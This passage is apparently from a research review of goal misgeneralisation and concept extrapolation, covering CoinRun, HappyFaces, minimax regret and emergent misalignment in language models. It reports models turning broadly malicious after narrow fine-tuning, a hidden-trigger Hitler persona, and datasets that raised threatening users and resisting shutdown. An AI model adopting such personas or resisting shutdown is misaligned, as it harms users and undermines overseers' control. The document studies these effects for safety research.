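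This is weak evidence, partly because three results fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. The paper attributes the effect to less varied output from the more conservative models, but output from all three versions was almost equally varied before the second stage. Staying near an earlier model is also a different kind of caution from hedging between candidate rewards.

### When every action is forbidden

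A long list of candidates can leave a conservative system with nothing it may do. Suppose it has 1,000 possible actions and each candidate forbids a random tenth of them. About 349 actions remain after 10 candidates, about 5 after 50, and probably none after 100. This conflicts with the aim of diversifying, because adding candidates makes the list more likely to include the intended concept but also more likely to rule out every action. Cohen and Hutter report an earlier experimental finding that extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

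Mohammedalamen and Bowling give formal definitions for situations in which an agent can't observe enough rewards. A problem is unsolvable if no policy is best under every reward function that fits what the agent can observe. It is hopeless if every policy is best under at least one of them, as when the agent never observes any reward. An unsolvable problem may still have a conservative policy, which is acceptable under all of these reward functions even if it isn't the best under any. In a hopeless problem, the agent can't rule out any policy as the best one without further assumptions, for example that similar situations have similar rewards. The watering robot did nearly as well as possible in some formally unsolvable problems when it used a learned reward model that generalised in this way.

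The system could also shorten its list with a cut-off like β, at the risk of dropping the intended concept. Cohen and Hutter's agent defers to its mentor when every option has a worst-case value of zero, but this doesn't help if the mentor is unavailable.

Doing nothing can also cause harm in such cases. An uncertain robot can safely stop on a dirt path, but a self-driving car that stops in the fast lane may cause a crash. Designers therefore have to score inaction like any other option under each candidate extrapolation of the concept.

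Suppose a hospital's lung and drain detectors give conflicting results for an X-ray at night, when no radiologist is on duty. If the system leaves the image in the ordinary queue, a patient with an untreated collapsed lung could die before morning. If it recommends a chest drain, a healthy patient could undergo a needless, risky procedure. The system can instead mark the image as urgent and alert the doctor on call, which is acceptable whichever detector is right.

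## Testing whether the system extended the right concept

A system may still be pursuing a proxy after it has produced candidates, asked a question or chosen a cautious policy. Its training results can't show whether it is, because the proxy and the intended concept led to the same behaviour in training. Researchers have to test the system in a setting where the two lead to different behaviour and observe which one it follows.

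### What a fair test needs

In a fair test, the proxy and the intended concept agree on every training example. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* measures this agreement with a spurious ratio, the share of examples on which the two agree. A ratio of 1 means they always agree, and 0.5 means the proxy does no better than a coin toss. If they disagree on 20 of 1,000 training examples, the ratio is 0.98, and a method could pass the test by giving those 20 examples more weight, without extending the concept to anything new.

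The test has to include situations where following the proxy and following the concept lead to different behavior, and the tester has to know how often a system that follows the proxy would succeed by accident. For example, a CoinRun agent that just runs to the right will collect any coin in its path.

The system must also get no information about which behaviour is rewarded in the new setting, though it may look at new cases, as DivDis and D-BAT do with unlabelled photos. Such information can leak in indirectly. A CoinRun level normally ends when the agent gets the coin, so an agent could learn something from the ending even without seeing a score.

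### Defining the failure

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, give a formal definition of goal misgeneralisation. Let *R* be the true reward, *E* the set of training environments and *E*′ the set of test environments. Write π for the agent's policy and π(*R*) for a policy that maximises *R*. The agent misgeneralises if there is another reward *R*′ such that

- in *E*, π ≈ π(*R*′) ≈ π(*R*)
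- in *E*′, π ≈ π(*R*′), but π(*R*′) is not close to π(*R*).

In CoinRun, the intended objective *R* gives a reward of 1 for getting the coin, and the behavioural objective *R*′ gives a reward of 1 for reaching the right-hand end.

Taken literally, this definition covers too much. Suppose an agent plays well in familiar levels but freezes in unfamiliar ones. Its behaviour perfectly fits a reward for doing exactly that, so the agent counts as pursuing the wrong goal when it has merely stopped working. The paper's informal description avoids this by requiring the agent to "act capably", but the formula omits that condition. Like Armstrong's test for splintering, the definition needs some restriction to natural rewards.

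The paper adapted its definition from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, whose own version addresses this problem. They compare two explanations of a path τ that the agent takes through the test environment. One treats the agent as pursuing some reward, and the other treats it as a device that follows fixed rules with no goal:

*p*_agent(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*)  and  *p*_device(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *d*) η(*d*).

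Here η is the prior probability of each reward *R* or device *d*. A policy misgeneralises if it earns little of the true reward in the test and *p*_agent is on average greater than *p*_device. A contrived reward with a low prior probability can't do much to make a broken agent look purposeful.

Langosco and colleagues tried this on scripted paths through a grid. One script always took the shortest path to where the goal had been during training, and the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was an agent with a goal. Another script wandered at random until it reached a memorised route, and the method gave it a probability of 0.07. The team acknowledges that the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger environments and that it is hard to choose a useful prior over goals, so in CoinRun they judged the agent's goal by its behaviour.

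### What happened when the coin moved

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test whether agents could play levels they had never seen. Langosco and colleagues later used it to test which goal agents had learned. They trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin next to the right-hand wall, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

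The team counted an agent that died or got stuck as a failure of skill, and one that missed the coin but reached the end as having pursued the wrong goal. They also calculated how often an agent would miss a coin it couldn't see. Even agents that had only ever found the coin at the end missed it somewhat less often, so the coin may have influenced them slightly. This is a little at odds with the later mentor study, which concluded that its agent probably didn't represent the coin at all.

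Goal misgeneralisation fell sharply when the team placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, and it fell further as they raised the share. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. But how much variety is needed depends on the game. In a maze where a mouse looks for cheese, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region near one corner, and the agent kept using location as a proxy until that region was quite large.

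These results make moving the coin during training an obvious remedy for CoinRun. They also show why a test of concept extrapolation can't allow even a few training levels with the coin moved, since 2% of 100,000 levels is 2,000 levels in which the agent can learn from the reward that the coin matters.

### Fifty levels and one human choice

Armstrong and colleagues kept the correlation complete. Their agent used ACE, which was then a proprietary algorithm of Aligned AI, and learned in these steps:

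1. It trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end and collected examples of situations that earned a reward and situations that didn't. Each example contained the last two images, to show movement, and a shaded bar to show the agent's action.
2. It explored 50 levels with the coin in random places. It moved mainly right, saved the images from the first 50 time steps and received no reward.
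3. ACE compared the new images with the old examples and produced two hypotheses about the reward. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.
4. A person looked at one high-scoring image for each hypothesis and chose the one that showed the intended goal.
5. The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps on levels with moved coins, using its own estimate of the chosen reward.

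A second version, the "prudent" agent, used no human choice and maximised the average of the two hypotheses. The team compared both versions with a standard agent, which had only the ordinary training, and with a baseline that moved or jumped to the right at random. They tested the trained agents on 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Levels where it got the coin | Gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
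| Baseline, always moves right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Prudent | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE with one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The paper describes the last result as a more than four-fold improvement over the standard agent. That figure compares the two agents' gains over the baseline (16.20 ÷ 3.63 ≈ 4.5). The agent in that result got about 21% more coins than the standard agent and missed 28.30% of coins, compared with the standard agent's 40.87%.

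Subtracting a baseline makes sense when an agent can get more than half the coins by accident, but the ratio depends heavily on which baseline you choose. Armstrong and colleagues think the standard agent's 3.63 points may come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava. If so, it gained nothing from seeking coins, and a ratio to that gain is meaningless. The difference of 12.57 points between the two trained agents is a better summary.

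Part of that difference could come from the ACE agent's 100,000 time steps of practice in levels with moved coins, which the standard agent didn't have. That is very little compared with the 200 million steps of ordinary training, but a fairer comparison would give another agent the same practice with "reach the right-hand end" as its reward. The paper doesn't report such a control. It also doesn't report how well an agent does when trained on randomly placed coins with the true reward, so we can't tell how many of the remaining 28.30% of coins an agent could have collected.

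The best evidence that the agent's goal changed comes from individual levels. In one, the standard agent jumps against the right-hand wall forever with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent turns back to get the coin. An agent whose only goal was to go right would have no reason to turn back. In another, the standard agent stays on the left because of monsters, while the ACE agent goes straight for the coin and finishes the level before the monsters reach it.

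With 50,000 test levels, the standard error of each coin rate is only about 0.2 percentage points, so random variation in the levels can't explain the differences. Random variation in training, such as in the starting weights, might explain some of them, and the paper mentions no repeated training runs or error bars. Langosco and colleagues, by contrast, found the same misgeneralisation across several random seeds.

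The coin rates also aren't comparable with the earlier study's. Armstrong and colleagues note that their scores are quite different. They report that one of the earlier researchers confirmed the two studies used different baselines, but considered the new scoring reasonable. Outsiders also couldn't repeat the experiment from the paper, which gives little detail about ACE beyond its use of unlabelled data and diversification. The 2025 ACE paper published an algorithm, but its experiments were on classifiers.

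The experiment meets most of the conditions for a fair test. The two goals were perfectly correlated in training, and the new levels separated them. The paper states that the agent got no explicit or implicit reward information in the new levels, although it doesn't explain how the team handled levels that ended at the coin. The human choice adds a little information, but the prudent agent beat the standard one without it. If the result holds up in repeated runs, it is good evidence that a system can use unrewarded experience of a simple game to produce two candidate goals, one of which is the intended one.

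The paper's title, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, goes further than the result, but its conclusion only calls success in one test environment "a good start". *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough in AI* (Kahn, 2023) reported the company's claim in Fortune, with the caveat that ACE still had to be proven in real-world testing. The article gives the coin rates correctly as 72% and 59%, but describes the baseline as an agent performing random actions. The baseline agent always moves right, which suits a game where the level runs from left to right much better than random actions do.

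Kahn also omits that a person had to choose between ACE's two hypotheses in the experiment. In his account, ACE tests which hypothesis best accounts for the new data, but levels without rewards contain no evidence about which goal the designers intended. The paper leaves automatic selection to later work.

### HappyFaces

Aligned AI also released HappyFaces, a benchmark for image classifiers described in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. Each image shows a face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. In the labelled images, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" and every other face has the word "SAD". Because the labels fit both the faces and the words, a classifier trained on these images could learn to classify images by either.

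The unlabelled images include all four combinations of face and word. An algorithm has to use them to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words. The test uses equal numbers of all four, so a classifier that uses only the words identifies every word correctly but only half the expressions.

The benchmark has two scores, both based on the mix rate, which here is the share of unlabelled images where face and word conflict. The first is the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers are more than 90% accurate. The second is the average performance over mix rates from 0% to 30%, scaled so that a perfect result is 1. The company calls the second score AUC, but it is unrelated to the AUC used in the X-ray study, which measures ranking.

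The company's own methods reached 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and averaged 0.903. An algorithm can score 0.75 by mostly random behaviour, and two copies of the word classifier would also average 0.75, with 100% on words and 50% on expressions. A score of 0.925 is 70% of the way from 0.75 to a perfect score, and 0.903 is about 61% of the way. The average also includes a mix rate of 0%, where the unlabelled images contain no sign that faces and words can conflict.

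One objection from readers of the announcement was that the task was closer to clustering than to handling unfamiliar data. An algorithm could sort the unlabelled images into four groups, use the labels to identify the two familiar groups, and build both classifiers by assigning the other two groups in opposite ways. This works because the data already contains all four combinations, but a deployed system may have to handle the first conflicting image it meets. The company accepts that the eventual aim is to detect the ambiguity from a single image.

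The clustering approach also reveals candidates that the benchmark leaves out. There are four ways to label two unfamiliar groups, and the benchmark includes only two of them. The other two produce the rules "happy if the face or the word is happy" and "happy only if both are", which also fit the labelled images perfectly. The benchmark relies on one human answer to choose a classifier, which is enough for its two candidates. If all four rules were candidates, a person who labelled an image of a smiling face and the word "SAD" as happy would rule out only two of them.

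Another reader asked how to stop people from cropping the images so that one classifier sees only the face and the other sees only the word. Cropping would be cheating because it relies on a person's knowledge of which features matter. The reader who had compared the task to clustering pointed out that a customer would want a commercial safety product to include such knowledge. Aligned AI answered that HappyFaces was a toy model of a tool that would help engineers notice splintering in systems they already monitor, and the reader accepted this.

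### Choosing levels that reveal the difference

If designers can build levels that separate the goal from the proxy, and can reward the agent correctly in them, they may not need to produce rival goals. But a few such levels may have too little effect on training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* analyses this problem and tests a way to increase the effect of these rare levels.

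The paper calls a level "distinguishing" if some policy that is ideal for the proxy does badly on the true goal. Suppose a mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese, which is in the corner of the maze in 99% of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once the agent is within 0.02 of the best possible average, this mouse can pass as fully trained. If the cheese moves in every level after deployment, the mouse will fail in nearly all of them. The paper proves more generally that ordinary training can produce such an agent whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the margin of error in training.

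In minimax-regret training, the adversary would give the corner-seeking mouse levels where the cheese is away from the corner, since its regret there is close to 1. An agent whose worst-case regret is within 0.02 of the lowest achievable will be within 0.02 of optimal under any mix of the available levels.

In practice, the adversary is imperfect. The researchers tested three maze games. The table shows approximately what share of levels had to be distinguishing levels for ordinary training to produce the intended goal.

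| Game | Intended goal | Proxy | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | open chests | collect keys | 10% |

The strongest adversary in the study stored difficult levels and made similar ones by moving walls and starting positions. When it could calculate the best possible score exactly, it prevented misgeneralisation in all three games at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

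That calculation requires a program that can solve every maze, and real tasks rarely have an equivalent. When the adversary instead estimated the best score from the agent's own past attempts, the method did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. The agent seldom earned a high score by chance in levels with few chests, so the adversary underestimated the best possible score there and neglected the levels that mattered most.

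An adversary that only looks for low scores is even worse. In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse couldn't reach the cheese in about 80% of the mazes that such an adversary stored. Using regret avoids this problem because regret is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score, which is zero when the task is impossible.

With no distinguishing levels, the strongest adversary also failed, unless the researchers let its edits move the cheese. Minimax regret and ACE therefore suit different situations. Minimax regret needs a way to create distinguishing levels and a reward that is correct in them, and the researchers acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such rare cases. ACE needs unrewarded examples of the new setting and someone to choose between the goals.

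### Which proxies a test rules out

An agent that passes one of these tests isn't following the proxy the tester had in mind, but it could still be following another. Even the failing CoinRun agent's behavior fitted two descriptions, because running right and running to the wall look the same in a normal level. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to tell them apart. The agent kept going through it all 114 times it got there, so "move right" was the better description.

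The same agent had a second network, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides training. The critic gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no significant difference to its estimates. The two networks had learned different proxies, and the agent's performance with moved coins would not have shown this.

Another of their experiments shows that the tester may not know the right answer either. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This is a failure only if the designers meant the shape, and we can't tell from the training whether they did. The ACE experiment changed the coin's position but not its appearance, so its result doesn't show whether the agent would prefer a red coin or a yellow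 gem.

Average scores can hide gaps too. The minimax-regret researchers took one maze layout and tested their agents with the cheese in each of 122 positions. Some agents that had mostly learned the right goal still failed to get the cheese in certain positions. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a larger survey that tests agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments, to try to predict from an agent's training which goal it will pursue.

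In all these experiments the researchers knew which features to separate because they had joined them themselves. With the hospital X-rays, nobody knew this in advance, and the idea of testing patients without drains separately came from a radiologist who reviewed the mistakes.

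## How language models extend concepts from ambiguous training

Most of the classifiers and agents in the earlier experiments had to learn the intended concept from their training data. A large language model already has concepts such as honesty, malice and the nineteenth century before fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Those examples often fit several of the model's concepts, so it can be unclear which ones they will strengthen. Even a model that asks its users for clarification can't ask its trainers which concept they meant.

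### A sentence spelt backwards

In 2022, someone at a conference in London challenged Armstrong to explain what concept extrapolation would mean for GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. He first thought of a story about a woman who goes to work repeatedly, until the text reveals that she is dead and that it is the weekend. The model could continue the pattern and write that she goes to work again, or it could write that she doesn't, either because she is dead or because it is the weekend.

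He then looked for a case in which the model's world had changed. GPT-3's world consists of letters and words, and its goal, as he put it, is to complete text the way a person would. In *GPT-3 and concept extrapolation*, he gave it "The rain in Spain stays mainly in the" with every word spelt backwards. The right answer was "nialp" ("plain" backwards). GPT-3 produced more backwards words, which read "get could I Jages' rain in and or rain in the quages" when reversed, followed by many repetitions. GPT-3 completed the sentence correctly when the words were spelt normally.

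One reader objected that a person given one second per word would do no better. Another replied that people can choose to think longer about a hard problem, which GPT-3 couldn't do. Spelling was also an obstacle, because GPT-3 reads text in chunks that often contain several letters. One reader had trained a much smaller model to reverse strings of letters, and it learned to do this only after the reader numbered the letters. A prompt that walked GPT-3 through the steps helped a little. GPT-3 recovered a version of the sentence, but then shuffled its words instead of reversing their letters.

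The example is weak evidence about concept extrapolation. GPT-3 could identify how the sentence ended and seemed to detect the reversed spelling, so it may only have lacked the skill to spell the answer. In goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, the system keeps its skills. Experiments since 2025 have produced failures closer to this, in which a fluent model learns a broader concept than its trainers intended.

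### Insecure code and malice

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) is the standard example. It fine-tuned a model on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws, without being asked to and without telling the user. Afterwards the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of misbehavior as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 preregistered questions. The 6% figure is more representative, because the team chose the eight questions for closer study.

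Two control datasets help to identify the cause. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe them as follows.

| Dataset | User's request | Assistant's code | Broad misalignment in the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | ordinary coding help | insecure | yes |
| Secure | ordinary coding help | secure | no |
| Educational | insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | same insecure code | no |

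The assistant's answers in the first and third datasets are identical, so insecure code alone can't explain the broad change. But the same answers suggest different things about the assistant, which seems malicious when it secretly gives a user flawed code and helpful when it supplies that code for a security course.

In the terms of concept extrapolation, "write insecure code" and "be malicious" are two candidates that both fit every example in the first dataset. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* describes the result with a sum over personas, the characters that a model can write as:

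P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | question, persona) × P(persona | question).

Suppose a malicious persona gives harmful answers half the time and the usual persona never does. If the malicious persona has a probability of 0.1%, the model gives harmful answers 0.05% of the time. If fine-tuning raises that probability to 20% for every question, the rate rises to 10%, even on subjects that were not in the training data.

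Emergent misalignment differs from a jailbreak, which gets a model to comply with harmful requests. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that an emergently misaligned model can still refuse such requests while giving worse answers to open-ended questions. It also cites evidence of emergent misalignment in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families.

Training data can cause broad misalignment without containing anything harmful. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. This caused some broad misalignment, while training on popular tastes did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model somehow treats the odd answers as signs of ill intent, but liking bad recorder music isn't malicious, so this explanation is less convincing here than it is for hidden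 security flaws.

### Old bird names and a dictator's biography

*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), by Betley and other colleagues, reports more shifts of this kind. Training on outdated names for birds led a model to behave as if it were living in the nineteenth century. The trainers might have meant "use these names for birds", but "write as someone from that period" fits the same examples.

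Another dataset mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, for example that the assistant's favourite composer was Wagner. These 90 questions all asked for answers in the same unusual format. The trained model normally identified as ChatGPT and behaved well, but when a question asked for that format, it could take on Hitler's persona and become broadly misaligned. When Dubiński and colleagues trained models on this data and asked the models for their names in that format, 31% of the answers contained "Hitler".

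Many people like Wagner, so that answer alone doesn't identify anyone. The model had to combine the answers to infer who they described. This inference is impressive, and a model that learned only the 90 separate answers would have been less capable. But better inference can make training riskier when the simplest explanation of the data is a persona that nobody wanted.

Such effects can also occur in commercial training. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that a dataset of business skills used to train Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest, an effect discovered after deployment.

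Ye and colleagues tested whether people could predict such side effects by reading the training data. They collected 6,575 small datasets that each increased at least one of eight behaviours, such as threatening users or resisting shutdown. They showed machine-learning researchers samples from 64 of these datasets and asked them to guess which behaviour each dataset increased. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets increased several of the behaviours.

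GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86% on the same test, though it often answered "resisting shutdown", a behaviour that two thirds of the datasets happened to cause. When only the behaviour each dataset was selected for counted as correct, the model scored 57%, the researchers 21% and random guessing 12.5%. The model still did better than the researchers, so developers could use a language model to screen training data, but GPT-5.6 Sol missed many cases.

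These datasets were synthetic, and the search favoured hard cases, so the effects of ordinary training data may be easier to predict. Some effects also failed to reappear when the team repeated the training. But 72% of the datasets raised the same behaviour in all five other models the team tried, so the side effects don't depend only on one model's quirks.

### Removing a concept during training

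If trainers know which unwanted concept fits their data, they can try to stop the model from using it. Concept ablation fine-tuning, or CAFT, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this inside the network. As a model reads text, it represents its current state as a long list of numbers called activations. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers. If *h* is the list and *u* is a direction of length 1, CAFT replaces *h* with

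*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u*) *u*.

For example, if *h* is (3, 4) and the unwanted concept lies along (0, 1), the result is (3, 0). The rest of the network no longer receives information along that direction, so training has to fit the examples without it. In the insecure code case, the aim is for the model to learn to write insecure code without becoming more malicious in general.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* compares its own method, GRASP, with two versions of CAFT on a coding model with 32 billion parameters. The two versions break the activations into candidate directions in different ways, and both require someone to label the unwanted directions. The right-hand column shows how often the model wrote insecure code on new coding tasks. Higher is better in this column because the training was supposed to teach the model to write insecure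 code.

| Method | Needs labels for the unwanted concept | Misaligned answers | Insecure code on coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | – | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | yes | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | yes | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP | no | 0.0% | 92.3% |

The first version of CAFT removed most of the misalignment but also weakened the intended behaviour. The misalignment figures leave out incoherent answers. With those included, the rate for ordinary fine-tuning was 59.1%, so the measured rate of misalignment depends heavily on how researchers score the answers.

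Nadaf found a much larger effect in a model with 14 billion parameters. He first used the model from before any harmful fine-tuning to find a small set of directions that separate reckless speakers from careful ones. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. This is good evidence that the broad concept existed before the narrow training, at least in this model.

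However, removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, and its score fell from 0.902 to zero. That behaviour was a kind of bad advice, and Nadaf suggests that being reckless on one subject may be part of being reckless in general. In that case, no method could remove the broad concept entirely and leave the narrow one intact. He also cautions that both scores came from the same alignment scale, so the two results aren't independent.

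The timing of the removal also matters. When Nadaf removed the directions only after fine-tuning, while the model was generating its answers, misalignment fell by just 36%. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on the test questions before the narrow fine-tuning could help predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

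### Finding the concept without a label

CAFT requires the trainers to know what they want to remove, but nobody expected insecure code to make a model praise Nazis. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, partly automate the search. They compare a model before and after a harmful fine-tuning run and look for internal features that changed. They keep those that can cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the harmful one. Then they start the training again with a penalty. For a feature linked to misalignment when it gets stronger, the penalty is

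max(0, *z* − *z*₀)²,

where *z*₀ is the feature's strength in the original model and *z* its strength in the model being trained. If the strength goes from 2 to 5, the penalty is 9, and if it falls to 1, there is none. This leaves the original use of the feature in place and discourages only an increase.

At one setting, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average across six kinds of training data, and performance on the narrow tasks fell by about 4%. With much longer training, the misalignment returned. Ustaomeroglu and Qu present evidence that it then came through other features or layers. Their method also needs a harmful model to study and test questions that reveal the harm, so it can't find a side effect that nobody has thought to test for.

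GRASP doesn't need such questions to find its direction. It works in three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way and record how its weights change.
2. In each part of the network, find the single strongest direction in that change, then discard the fine-tuned model.
3. Fine-tune the original model again, but remove the part of every update that lies along that direction.

The method assumes that the unwanted concept pushes the weights the same way in every example, while the task pushes them in many different ways. Examples of insecure code, for instance, include database attacks, memory errors and passwords left in programs, but the malicious persona is the same in all of them. If the task is spread evenly over 25 directions, removing one reduces the task's contribution by at most about 1/√25, or 20%, ignoring a constant factor. For a very simple task, the strongest direction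 could be the task itself.

GRASP also worked on two other datasets. When the training data was bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment from 2.7% to 0.5% without making the model any worse at giving the bad advice. The other dataset was right-leaning financial advice from Reddit. Ordinary fine-tuning on it raised the probability of right-leaning answers to unrelated political questions from 0.336 to 0.473. With GRASP, it rose to 0.397.

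These results are promising because a method that used labels to find the direction did worse over longer training. Its misalignment rate rose from 1.0% after one pass through the insecure code to 9.8% after two, while GRASP's stayed at zero. But GRASP identifies the strongest shared direction, and people still have to decide whether they want it. For example, a publisher might want the political slant in its financial column but not elsewhere. ACE, which separated tampered measurements from good outcomes in small language models, at least produces two candidates that a person can compare.

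### Naming the unwanted trait in the prompt

Inoculation prompting changes only the text of the training examples, by adding a system prompt (a standing instruction before the conversation) that tells the model to show the unwanted trait. Trainers fine-tune the model on these examples and then use it without the instruction.

Tan and colleagues showed this with maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. A model trained on them in the ordinary way used both Spanish and capitals elsewhere. When the team added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples, the model later answered in English but often still used capitals. When they added an instruction about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

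The proposed explanation is that training changes a model most when the model gives the examples a low probability. The training loss for an answer is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave it. Suppose a Spanish answer has a probability of 1% without the instruction and 90% with it. The loss is 4.6 without the instruction and 0.1 with it, so training with the instruction does little to make the model more likely to use Spanish in general. The capitals still have a low probability, so the model learns to use them everywhere.

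To test this, the team first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, even though it doesn't mention the language. The effect was weaker in a matching test with a character called Alice, who writes in capitals. The explanation is therefore plausible but incomplete.

The same approach reduced emergent misalignment. Models trained on insecure code, cheating at tasks or unpopular tastes gave far fewer misaligned answers in ordinary use when their training examples included "You are a malicious, evil assistant", but they kept the narrow behaviour. A prompt that mentioned writing code but not the flaws had no such effect, so the content of the instruction matters, not just its presence.

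Inoculation is much simpler than changing the network, and Anthropic has used it in training its own models, according to Dubiński and colleagues. Trainers still have to describe the trait, though a vague description can be enough. In one test, the model had learned to misbehave only when a secret trigger appeared, and an instruction about "an unusual token" blocked this without naming the trigger. An instruction that didn't mention a trigger was much less effective. Trainers who can't predict the side effects of their data, like most of the researchers in Ye and colleagues' study, wouldn't know which description to write.

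The exact wording of the prompt can also matter. Prompts that mentioned malice worked better against insecure code than prompts that mentioned only evil. In one of the models, inoculating against Spanish also made it learn less about capitals.

### When the trait comes back

An inoculated model can still show the trait in some contexts. Tan and colleagues found that even the instruction "You write secure code" could bring misalignment back in a model inoculated against insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" could also bring it back, though these prompts had no such effect on the original model.

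Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models on the Hitler data with the inoculation instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, seven of them gave Hitler's name at most 1% of the time. When prompted with the training instruction, the nine models in which the inoculation had worked gave his name nearly 100% of the time, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. The prompts "When roleplaying, be funny!" and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in some of the models.

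This looks like another case of ambiguous training. Every inoculated example had the same instruction, so the data didn't show which part of it the model should respond to. The model might link the persona to the instruction's meaning, to the word "roleplaying" or to any instruction about characters. If it relied on the wording, it could treat an instruction and its opposite similarly. Varying the instruction doesn't reliably solve this. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word in several different instructions, but all the cues it tested raised misalignment, and negating the instruction often failed to prevent this.

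The triggers are partly predictable. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that bring back the most suppressed behaviour tend to produce activations similar to those from the inoculation instruction. This similarity predicted a trigger's strength better than comparisons of the text alone. Developers might use it to choose which prompts to test, since they can't test them all.

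Diluting the harmful data can hide the problem in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when the team changed a question about boredom on a road trip to one about boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The misalignment extended well beyond recipes, but only to subjects connected with fish or the sea.

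GPT-4o trained on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers in the format of a Python program. A developer who ran only the standard questions would have concluded that mixing in helpful conversations had worked. Training first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations lowered the rate in the Python format to 0.41%.

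### Stated reasons and written principles

The educational version of the insecure code dataset tests whether giving a reason for the code changes what a model learns. The reason seemed to prevent misalignment in the original tests, but Dubiński and colleagues later added a note to the usual questions saying that the answers were for a class. With the note, GPT-4.1 models trained on this dataset gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time on average, compared with almost never without it. GPT-4o showed little of this effect, at 0.3%.

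Nadaf's results are less favourable to the idea that stating a reason helps. The first training step on ordinary insecure code pushed his 14-billion-parameter model slightly more towards misaligned answers than the first step on the educational version, which gives a reason for the insecure code. But after training, models trained on the educational version gave more misaligned answers (4.5% to 8.0%) than those trained on the ordinary version (1.8% to 5.2%), so the stated reason gave no visible protection. With rates this low, the reversal might not hold up, but it suggests that an explanation may not work for every model.

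Reasoning written by a model may help more than a fixed note. Dubiński and colleagues trained models to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation instruction. Including step-by-step reasoning in the training examples reduced, but didn't eliminate, the misalignment that related prompts could bring back. Training a model on its own answers also helped in some cases. When later given the inoculation instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 11.6% of the standard questions if it had trained on its own wrong answers, compared with 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. Training on its own answers didn't reliably help Qwen3-32B.

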